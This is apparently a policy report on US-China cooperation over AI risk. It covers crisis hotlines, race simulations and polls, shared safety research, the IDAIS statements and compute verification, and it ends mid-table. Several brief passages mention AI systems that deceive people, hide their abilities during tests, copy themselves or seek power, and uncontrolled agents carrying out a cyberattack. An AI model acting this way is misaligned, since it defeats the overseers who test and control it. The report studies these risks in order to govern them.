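American officials have struggled for decades to reach their Chinese counterparts in a crisis. On Sunday, 1 April 2001, an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed in Hainan, China. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, needed almost half a day to find someone to talk to at the foreign ministry, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). Prueher recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days* that the ministry was not accepting calls. ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016) adds that nobody was there when he first sought a meeting, at about eight in the morning.

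The United States and China agreed to set up a military hotline in 2008. To use it, one capital must request a call or video conference, and the other has at least 48 hours to reply. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) quotes a former Pentagon adviser on what happened when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009: "No one answered. It just rang." Officials from the two armed forces spoke about 24 hours later.

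In May 2021 the office of the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried three times to reach China's top military officer without success. According to The San Juan Daily Star, the Chinese newspaper Global Times replied that Beijing had offered Austin a conversation with its defense minister instead, so the two sides may have disagreed about which officials should talk. After the balloon incident of 2023, the minister refused Austin's call, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

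David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 hotline arrangement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings, but promised to call back when an American raised anything sensitive. Chinese generals cannot easily improvise because political leaders make decisions slowly and collectively. Beijing also suspects that Washington uses hotlines to escape the consequences of its provocations. Michael Green, a former White House adviser, told The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that Chinese leaders fear encouraging or normalising such behaviour. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that accepting a call during a crisis might look like giving in.

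Given this record, successful test messages on the AI incident channel would not guarantee an answer in an emergency. An AI accident might be easier to discuss than a spy plane if neither government had caused it deliberately. But if the model involved belonged to an American company, Beijing could still see a warning from Washington as an attempt to avoid blame.

### Conditions for success

The table compares the cases on four conditions that people often consider important.

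| Case | Both feared the danger | Revealed little | Each could see whether the other complied | A crisis came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permissive action links | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Incidents at Sea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many small ones |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Partly | Some test data | Yes | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention | No | Yes | No | No |
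| US-China military line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in 2001 |

The first condition matters most when the danger comes from a country's own arsenal. American and Soviet leaders both had reason to fear an unauthorised launch by one of their own officers, but the Soviet leadership saw its biological weapons as an asset and so had a reason to cheat. Losing control of AI gives leaders a reason for fear similar to that of an unauthorised launch, but only if they believe it could happen to them.

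The four conditions are not enough. The US-China hotline met them about as well as the Moscow-Washington hotline did, but Chinese officials still did not answer. The two governments also need to agree that talking during a crisis is useful, and Washington and Beijing often have not agreed on this.

A crisis can make agreement easier, as the Cuban missile crisis did, though the Joint Verification Experiment came from a thaw in relations. AI may already have produced its own near miss. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) recounts, from CNN's reporting, that in spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. The public learned of the incident only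 in September. The Cuban crisis frightened both leaders at once, but an incident that one government keeps secret cannot persuade the other to cooperate.

Studying only famous successes can also be misleading. Suppose rivals tried 20 safety measures, 15 of them after a crisis, and only four worked, all after a crisis. Someone who studied only those four would conclude that crises lead to cooperation, even though 11 of the 15 attempts made after a crisis failed. No complete list of real attempts exists, so we can't calculate the actual success rate. People who want more cooperation on AI also have a reason to choose encouraging examples.

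Safety cooperation between rivals can fade even after a good start. In 2016 China and the United States opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says that strategic competition has since derailed their official work on the subject. Experts from the two countries still met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue.

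The successes also required little sacrifice. The hotline and the naval rules left both arsenals intact, and the Joint Verification Experiment helped enforce a limit that both governments had accepted in principle 14 years earlier. The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest of these cases to a ban on superintelligence, because it required states to give up an entire class of weapons. It failed badly in the Soviet Union.

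### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Cold War governments controlled the weapons they negotiated about. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, commanded the Soviet ships it covered, and the scientists in the Joint Verification Experiment came from government weapons laboratories, whereas Scott Bessent and He Lifeng do not run any AI developers. A careful AI company might also lose customers to a competitor, a risk that naval captains did not face when they kept a safe distance. But private development also allows companies and academics to cooperate across borders for their own reasons, even when their governments are barely speaking.

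Software is also much easier to copy than a nuclear weapon. A lock on a warhead works partly because soldiers guard the warhead and a thief would find it very hard to build another. An open model has no such guards, and anyone can copy it. Easy copying could help safety too, because every developer could adopt a good safety method with little effort, while each nuclear weapon needed its own lock.

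Nuclear negotiators were also limiting things they could count or measure. In 1988 the two sides disagreed about instruments, but both wanted to measure the size of an explosion. AI has no equivalent unit. A model's danger depends on what tools it can use, who is using it and how they have modified it, so two inspectors could examine the same model and reach different conclusions.

Agreements on AI would also have to keep up with the technology. The hotline took about six months from the formal American proposal to a signed agreement, the naval rules took four years, and the test ban took 16 years from signature to ratification. Six months is roughly the gap between American and Chinese frontier models. A verification agreement that took 16 years would probably cover AI systems no longer in use.

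Some AI safety methods also make a model more capable, whereas the early nuclear locks did not make a bomb more destructive. For this reason, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends that Washington consider working with China on incident reporting and risk management procedures instead of technical problems. RAND also concludes from the history of the nuclear locks that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, which is a reason to start early. If American and Chinese specialists first meet during a crisis, they may have to explain complicated systems to strangers who have little reason to believe them.

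## What simulated races and opinion surveys show

No government has yet had to decide whether to slow down while a rival was close to superintelligence. Researchers have therefore used simulated AI races to see how people react, and pollsters have asked Americans whether they would accept stricter AI rules even if China gained the lead.

### Role-playing the race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the future of AI. Players usually form four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). A full game takes four to five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, a professor at Wichita State University who helped create it, told Axios that attempts at a shorter version had not worked.

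Across 43 sessions over four years, the game's facilitators saw teams repeatedly reach international agreements and then struggle to make them hold. These observations come from their experience running the game, not from comparing games played under different conditions. They are more useful for finding ways an agreement could fail than for estimating how often real rivals would cooperate.

*Beyond human control* (2025), a TIME article, describes a simulation in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The players chose the export ban, but the moderator decided its consequences. A moderator who thought a ban would make China negotiate could have announced talks instead.

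Organisers can also influence the result through the roles they assign. One person played two exercises in a format from the AI Futures Project. In the first, the American government was competent and very worried about AI. It led an international agreement to pause, and humanity won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and everyone else behaved roughly as people expect them to in reality. The AI systems won easily, and the player thought China had much less leverage than the United States. Two games prove little, but they suggest that a cautious government may achieve more if its country is in the lead. They can't show whether either government would become that cautious, because the organisers decided this before play began.

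RAND's exercises are shorter and focus on American decisions. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who discuss a crisis and recommend what the president should do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support.

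Participants who feared falling behind more than they feared a threat to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach a general understanding with China. Participants who thought the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would require the government to bypass its normal procedures.

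This fits the race models, in which a state's choice depends on how bad it thinks a catastrophe would be compared with defeat. But Predd and colleagues told participants that Beijing had begun a crash programme, and real American officials cannot be sure of this because there is little evidence for it. Nobody played the Chinese government, so nobody could accept or reject the entente on its behalf. The exercise is good evidence that well-informed Americans would disagree about what to do, and that some would consider a deal even after learning that China was racing.

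In a companion report, also titled *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of a scenario in which a huge cyberattack hits the United States and nobody knows who is responsible. About a week later in the game, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China or a rogue AI, so a government that guessed wrong might retaliate against a country whose help it needed. They wanted a way to analyse unfamiliar AI systems quickly, and many thought this would require help from AI companies.

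### A race in the laboratory

Each exercise was run only a few times, so it is hard to tell which part of a scenario caused a decision. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a much simpler race with many more players. They recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Players competed in pairs, each running a company in a simulated race and choosing safe or unsafe development in every round.

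A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points instead of 1 if the rival was safe, and 2 points instead of 0.6 if the rival was unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player ahead at the end received 100 points, and tied players received 50 each.

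The winner could still lose all their earnings to a setback. If they had chosen unsafe development in every round, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Choosing it in half of the rounds halved that chance. The loser faced no such risk.

The table shows the average earnings of a player who makes the same choice in every round. Under these rules, a race is expected to last nine rounds, so the figures are for a race of that length.

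| Own choice in every round | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 59 | 5 |
| Unsafe, 10% maximum risk | 109 | 61 |
| Unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 49 | 27 |
| Unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12 | 7 |

At 10%, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player who must choose one course for the whole race does best by matching the rival, as in a trust dilemma.

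Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, before collecting any data, that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%. They also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to choose unsafe development more often. Neither prediction was right. The table suggests one possible reason for the first failure, which is that the higher risk made unsafe development less profitable without changing the best reply to a steady rival. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, did take somewhat more risks. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the paper's statistics and discussion both point this way.)

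The rival's last move was a better predictor. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, so a player with a 50% chance otherwise would have a chance of about 70%. Part of this effect may arise because some pairs were reckless throughout. A second analysis that allowed for differences between pairs gave an estimate less than half as large as the comparable version of the first, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

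The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. When a player had just made an unsafe choice, the estimates were reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to make another. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

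Every player had a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the risk-taking came from competition. A setback also hurt only the company that had taken the risk, whereas people in both countries could suffer if either lost control of a superintelligence. Governments might be more careful than the players because of this shared danger, or each might be tempted to leave burdensome precautions to the other. The players were also members of the public competing for small sums, with no advisers, voters or armed forces to consider.

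### What Americans say about slowing down

Large majorities of Americans favour slower AI development when the question does not mention a rival. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026, 71% said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In earlier polling by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger regulation, 82% preferred slowing AI down, TIME reported in 2024.

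Many Americans also want their country to lead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June. In it, 43% said it was extremely or very important "for the U.S. to be the world's leader" in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54% against 34%), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to do so.

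Support looks much higher in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which is based on a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more, and the same share gave at least a 6 for how concerned they would be if China became the leader. Much of the difference from Pew's result comes from which answers each organisation counted as support. Counting only ratings of 8 or more lowers RAND's figure to about 57%, and including "somewhat" answers raises Pew's to 77%.

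RAND concluded from a survey that the public agrees with the White House that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. The survey doesn't establish this, because respondents were never asked what they would give up to win. Someone could rate American leadership at 9 out of 10 and still want a dangerous model delayed for a year.

The research firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI rules even if this might mean losing America's lead to China, as Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less keen on regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than opposed it. In a survey of 2,299 voters in March 2025, a majority also wanted stricter rules, even if American companies became less competitive. Most of those voters also wanted to keep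 America's lead and slow China's AI development.

This is the most direct evidence on the question, but Swartz doesn't give the exact wording or the percentages, so the majority could be narrow or overwhelming. The choice was also mild. "Stricter rules" could mean anything from labels on AI-generated images to a halt in training, and voters might answer differently if they expected China to build superintelligence first.

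An older survey suggests that mentioning China can increase support for rapid AI development. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same question twice in a survey published by mid-2024. At first, 19% supported letting Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After respondents had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, support rose to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. However, people who hear an argument and then face the same question again may guess which answer the pollster wants. A better test would give the warning to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves.

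Sponsors can influence the results in the other direction too. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, March 2026) reports on a poll in which AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than American leadership over China in technology. The poll was commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition representing actors, musicians and writers, many of whose jobs are threatened by AI. The greater popularity of these protections also doesn't show that people would sacrifice American leadership to get them.

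Many respondents are mistaken about who is ahead. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI and only 12% said the United States was, although American models lead by about half a year. Another 18% thought the countries were level, and 33% were unsure. People who think the United States is behind may be unmoved by warnings that caution would lose the American lead, or they may be more eager to catch up. Pollsters could test this by telling some respondents who leads and by how much before asking whether to slow down.

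These polls offer little evidence for politicians who say voters demand speed. But they record opinions about a distant choice, and support for caution could fall quickly if a Chinese company released the world's best model.

### Opinion in China and among experts

There appears to be no published survey that asks people in China whether their country should slow AI development if the United States might not. The closest is *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about military AI. Respondents judged six uses that varied in lethality and human control. They did not reject military AI in general, and those who considered AI beneficial were much more supportive.

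The researchers had expected people who saw greater risks in AI to support its military use less, but found the opposite. Some respondents may have thought their own army should have such a powerful and dangerous technology. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for an arms race as well as for restraint, though the survey did not ask people to choose between the two.

A Chinese version of the American polls would be hard to interpret. China restricts surveys by foreign organisations, and respondents may hesitate to criticise a national priority to a stranger. Even if most people sincerely favoured slowing down, their opinion would put less pressure on leaders who do not face competitive elections. But the Chinese government pays attention to public discontent, so opinion about lost jobs or unsafe products could still affect its rules.

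Expert opinion on this choice is poorly measured as well. Researchers have asked thousands of AI specialists how soon powerful systems might arrive and how dangerous they could be, but apparently not whether their country should slow down if its rival kept going. The RAND exercises come closest, but RAND chose participants for their careers and knowledge, not to represent any profession. A survey could ask American and Chinese specialists this question, and also how they expect the other group to answer. If both groups favoured restraint but expected the other to race, learning the other's actual view might be enough to change some minds.

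## Safety work that rivals could share

American and Chinese experts can work together on safety without first agreeing to slow AI development. For instance, they could compare ways of testing models while their companies keep competing. But safety research can also make AI more powerful or reveal a country's secrets, so each government has reason to ask what its rival would gain from a joint project.

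### Four questions about a joint project

Bucknall and colleagues suggest judging a proposed project by four questions:

- Would it advance dangerous AI capabilities in general?
- Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as the weak points of a power grid?
- Would it give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

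A capability externality is a gain in an AI system's power that comes as a by-product of safety research. For example, people who test a model for dangerous abilities want to see the most it can do, so they look for instructions that bring out its best performance. Companies can use the same instructions to improve their products. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have the instruction built in.

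Such a gain can speed up both countries or only one. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and a shared method saves each country two months of work. The lead stays at six months, but both reach dangerous capabilities sooner. If American companies already had the method, sharing it would cut their lead to four months.

The table gives the paper's risk ratings for four areas of research.

| Area | General capabilities | Helping the rival | Exposing secrets | Chance to do harm |
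|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Researchers working on verification look for ways to check claims, such as a company's statement of how much computing power it used to train a model. Confirming the figure does not improve the model. The two sides can also agree in advance on what a check will reveal, as countries did under the Open Skies Treaty, which let them fly over each other's territory using only sensors with an agreed resolution. The main risks come from building the tools. Designing a monitor for AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips, and a partner could plant a flaw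 and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as companies' safety frameworks. Sharing them carries little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The US and China could agree on a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what to report and to whom, which their new incident channel still lacks. Countries could also agree on standards for protecting model weights without revealing their own defences. But governments and companies sometimes use international standards to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues accuse some Chinese organisations of doing this in telecommunications, though they consider it an exception.

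Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use. Sharing a general program for running tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, reveals little. Sharing a cluster of AI chips is riskier, because a partner could tamper with the cluster or use it to build a harmful system. However, the other partners would be more likely to notice this on a shared cluster than on a private one.

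Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Rivals could safely share many tests for false or biased answers. Tests for hacking or weapons skills are riskier to share because they draw on sensitive knowledge and give a developer who wants those skills a way to measure progress. If the two countries tested models jointly, one might need access to the other's unreleased systems.

Bucknall and colleagues therefore favour verification and protocols, though they don't rule out the other two areas. Their ratings are judgements and cover only the risks of cooperation, leaving the benefits to later research. That gap matters most for protocols, which are safe to share largely because they contain little that is new. Sharing a protocol could spread a known precaution to careless developers, but nobody could learn from it how to control a superintelligence. Verification might achieve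 more, because it could give rivals reason to believe each other's promises to hold back.

### The problem of testing for biological weapons

To find out whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, testers need to know which steps novices usually fail at and what a correct answer looks like. A good set of questions and answers is therefore a partial guide to making the virus. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by ASIS International, warns that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons might inadvertently violate security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the relevant data is also classified.

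The United States and China would have further reasons for caution. A list of the pathogens one country tests for could show the other which attacks it fears most. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, so either government might also wonder whether its partner wanted the information for defence or for weapons.

Each country could run its own tests and share only its conclusions. In April 2026, Western and Chinese scientists recommended that leading AI countries build domestic capacity to test models for biological and cyber risks. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") contains their full statement. Running separate tests keeps the test questions secret, but each country then has to trust the other's results.

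According to Bucknall and colleagues, early prototypes suggest that secure computing can let testers examine a model while keeping their test data private. The test results would still reveal something about the model's capabilities, so a company might refuse to let a rival country test its best model.

Countries can also cooperate on defences that don't involve the models. American and Chinese experts did this at an unofficial meeting in Beijing in November 2025, organised by NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. Their joint statement called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. It also said nobody should ever create mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. The experts didn't have to exchange instructions for making a pathogen to agree on any of this.

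These agreements bind few people. Only the two chairs signed the Beijing statement. INHR and CNAS, the two organisations behind another unofficial dialogue, published its recommendations on AI and biology in December 2025 but cautioned that these did not necessarily reflect every participant's views (INHR/CNAS, 2025).

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Talks on a topic that is safe to discuss may still make no progress if only one country cares about it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for shared concerns in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They collected laws, standards, policies and company papers in April 2024 and read them in the original languages. They labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation discussed. Two authors independently judged how far the countries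 agreed on each subject, then discussed and settled their differences.

| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together companies, experts and officials |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; AI that people cannot explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; simulated attacks |
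| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

Agreement is strongest on uncontroversial subjects. Almost any government would want AI to be reliable and would consult experts about it. Agreement is weak on limits to computing power, which would affect the race most directly.

The two countries can also use similar words for different concerns. The concern in the American documents was how much more AI would help someone build a chemical or biological weapon than the internet would. In China, a safety benchmark from CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, listed hazardous chemicals as illegal content alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass a content test by refusing to name a poison and still help a chemist solve a production problem. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological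 weapons in a 2024 safety standard, but removed the reference from a later draft.

The comparison also drew on a different mix of sources for each country. Company documents supplied 48% of the Chinese passages but only 12% of the American ones, and 85% of the American passages came from the executive branch. Some of the apparent differences between the countries may therefore be differences between companies and governments. The American material also relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how consistently different readers labelled the same passage, so it is hard to know how much the results depend on individual judgement.

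Although weapons tests are sensitive, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss how to evaluate models for capabilities that threaten national security. Officials could do this and still heed the warnings from Bucknall and colleagues if they agreed on what to test for and what result should cause alarm, but kept the test questions secret. Technical bodies could separately develop standards for ordinary commercial products. Companies in both countries would have a reason to take part because they sell AI abroad.

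Siddiqui helped lead both studies and works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises talks between Western and Chinese scientists. His job gives him direct knowledge of what participants are willing to discuss, but also a stake in concluding that there are many topics they could discuss.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Safe AI Forum's main project is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first meeting in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account of the series, the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement.

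| Meeting | Main subject | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Independent audits, monitoring of large data centres, and red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks from AGI | Red lines against self-copying, power-seeking, deception, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety as a global public good | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, and research on verification |
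| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI systems that deceive people | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that others can check, and systems designed for safety from the start |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors | Testing before release, delays where necessary, and better defences |

The early statements proposed demanding measures. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces the Ditchley Park statement, which would have required developers to shut down every copy of an AI system that crossed a red line. The Venice statement, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggested that countries could deny market access to those that broke global standards.

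Some of the red lines are hard to apply. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* would let an AI system make copies of itself or improve itself only if people had explicitly agreed to this and were helping. That rule would prevent fully automated AI research. But a company could let AI systems do nearly all the work and have an engineer approve each new model with little scrutiny.

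The London statement is more specific and addresses a nearer danger. It warned that within a year, attackers with few resources could gain some hacking abilities that only states had possessed. It called for governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and delay a model's release. A legal agreement would enforce these rules, so they would not depend on voluntary promises alone. The scientists considered delays especially important for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Chinese signatories therefore endorsed a rule that could restrict some of China's most successful companies. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) publicised the statement, so the Chinese signatories did not have to hide their support for such limits at home.

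Some participants have access to power, especially on the Chinese side. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists two CAICT staff and an Anthropic researcher among the Shanghai signatories. Nobody listed as working for OpenAI or Google signed any of the first four statements.

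### The Singapore Consensus

A broader group took part in a Singapore conference on AI safety research in May 2026. The resulting report, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes also contributed. The report lists nobody from DeepSeek or from CAISI, the American government's testing centre.

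The 2025 report divided safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 update adds preparing society for failures and misuse, because recent incidents showed that prevention was not enough. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving them no more access than they need and making sure people can interrupt them. The companion report is a good example of a shared protocol because it draws on rules from the United States and China, among others.

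The contributors think rivals often have a mutual interest in research on managing AI's risks, at least when it doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property. But some of their priorities would be much easier to share than others. Both countries could benefit from methods that stop people from retraining an open model to restore dangerous knowledge. More demanding tests of a model's hacking ability would raise the same problems as tests for weapons skills. Research on models that hide their abilities during tests is somewhere in between, since a technique that exposes a hidden skill could also help a developer use it.

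The consensus covers research priorities and does not commit any company to a policy. This limit matters because, according to the report, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers also need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. More joint research will do little to make companies take precautions they already understand but consider too expensive.

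### Effects on policy

Government decisions are difficult to trace to any of these dialogues. In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI. The first IDAIS meeting produced its statement only a day before the Bletchley summit opened, probably too late to influence the declaration much. The London statement's concern with non-state actors matched the aim Bessent gave the official talks a month later, but he was already worried about attacks on banks.

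The route to policy is more plausible in China. After both the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", though this is the organisers' description. Wei Kai, one of the CAICT staff who signed in Shanghai, also chairs a working group in the industry alliance behind the Chinese companies' safety commitments. But those commitments came out nine months after the Beijing meeting and did not include red lines, which were the main request in the Beijing statement.

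Chinese leaders have since adopted some of the same language. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum* describes this as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but cautions that he may not have meant what safety researchers mean by the term. An essay published the day before in the party's theory journal appeared to use a wider idea of human control that included preserving people's judgement and power. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study of China's AI safety institute similarly concluded that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems but take different forms in each. The dialogues may have helped spread these ideas, but Chinese scientists and the incidents of 2026 could have done so without them.

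### Objections to unofficial cooperation

Critics of cooperation can point to cases in which American research centres helped China's technology industry, such as the laboratory Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. In 2015 a team there invented residual networks, a design that made it much easier to train large AI systems and advanced the field worldwide. Microsoft gained from the laboratory too, but a government trying to preserve a lead might still regret that it opened.

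Microsoft's laboratory did general AI research, though, and residual networks would clearly have failed the question about advancing capabilities. A public statement about red lines reveals far less. Private conversations are riskier because an engineer might mention an unpublished method while explaining a safety problem. American companies publish less about their best models than many Chinese ones do, so they have more to lose from such a disclosure. They can reduce the risk by agreeing on topics beforehand and sending people who know what they may not discuss.

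China could also use talks to improve its image or delay American action. The German Marshall Fund warned before the September summit that recent US-China engagement had "yielded little other than frustration". Unofficial talks can do little to delay American companies, however, because they do not require anyone to stop work. They could do harm if politicians treated a joint statement as a substitute for regulation. American companies can also use talks for publicity. A developer in either country would better show its sincerity by adopting a costly test after its staff endorse it at a conference. The German Marshall Fund still favours talks because they could prepare the two countries for more serious coordination as the risks become clearer.

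The most serious objection is that participants in safety dialogues lack power. The experts who attend are also likely to be more worried about AI than their colleagues or governments. There was evidence of this gap before a 2026 United Nations dialogue on AI, which received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

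Some participants can act without their governments. Company researchers can change how they test a model, and CAICT can add a danger to its benchmark. Experts can also prepare material for officials to use later. For the incident channel, they could draft a definition of an incident and a standard message, then test both on invented cases. The governments would still have to approve the result, but approving it wouldn't require them to reveal a weapons test or slow down a company.

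## How each side could check the other's promises

A country that limits its AI while its rival secretly carries on may fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the country may also still face the danger from its rival's systems. Each government therefore wants good evidence that the other is keeping its promise.

Such evidence is hard to get because a data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or train a forbidden model. An inspector who examined the software would learn more, but could also steal it. Existing rules rely on what companies report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed limits based on computing power in three jurisdictions, including the United States, and found that none had an independent technical way to check the reported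 figures.

A promise is easier to check if it refers to something outsiders can count or measure. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, describe this as turning goals into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, a cap on the computing power used in any single training run gives an inspector something to measure, while a promise to develop AI responsibly does not.

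### How many chips a forbidden run would need

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of simple calculations, or operations, it takes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, four of which would cap the size of training runs. The strictest is a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Two other proposals would allow a thousand times as many.

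A cap of 10²⁶ operations would fall between these. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, one chip would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), so reaching the cap in that time would take about 29,000 chips. The table gives the same calculation for other caps, with power figures based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 of these chips draw about 10 megawatts.

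| Cap (operations) | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
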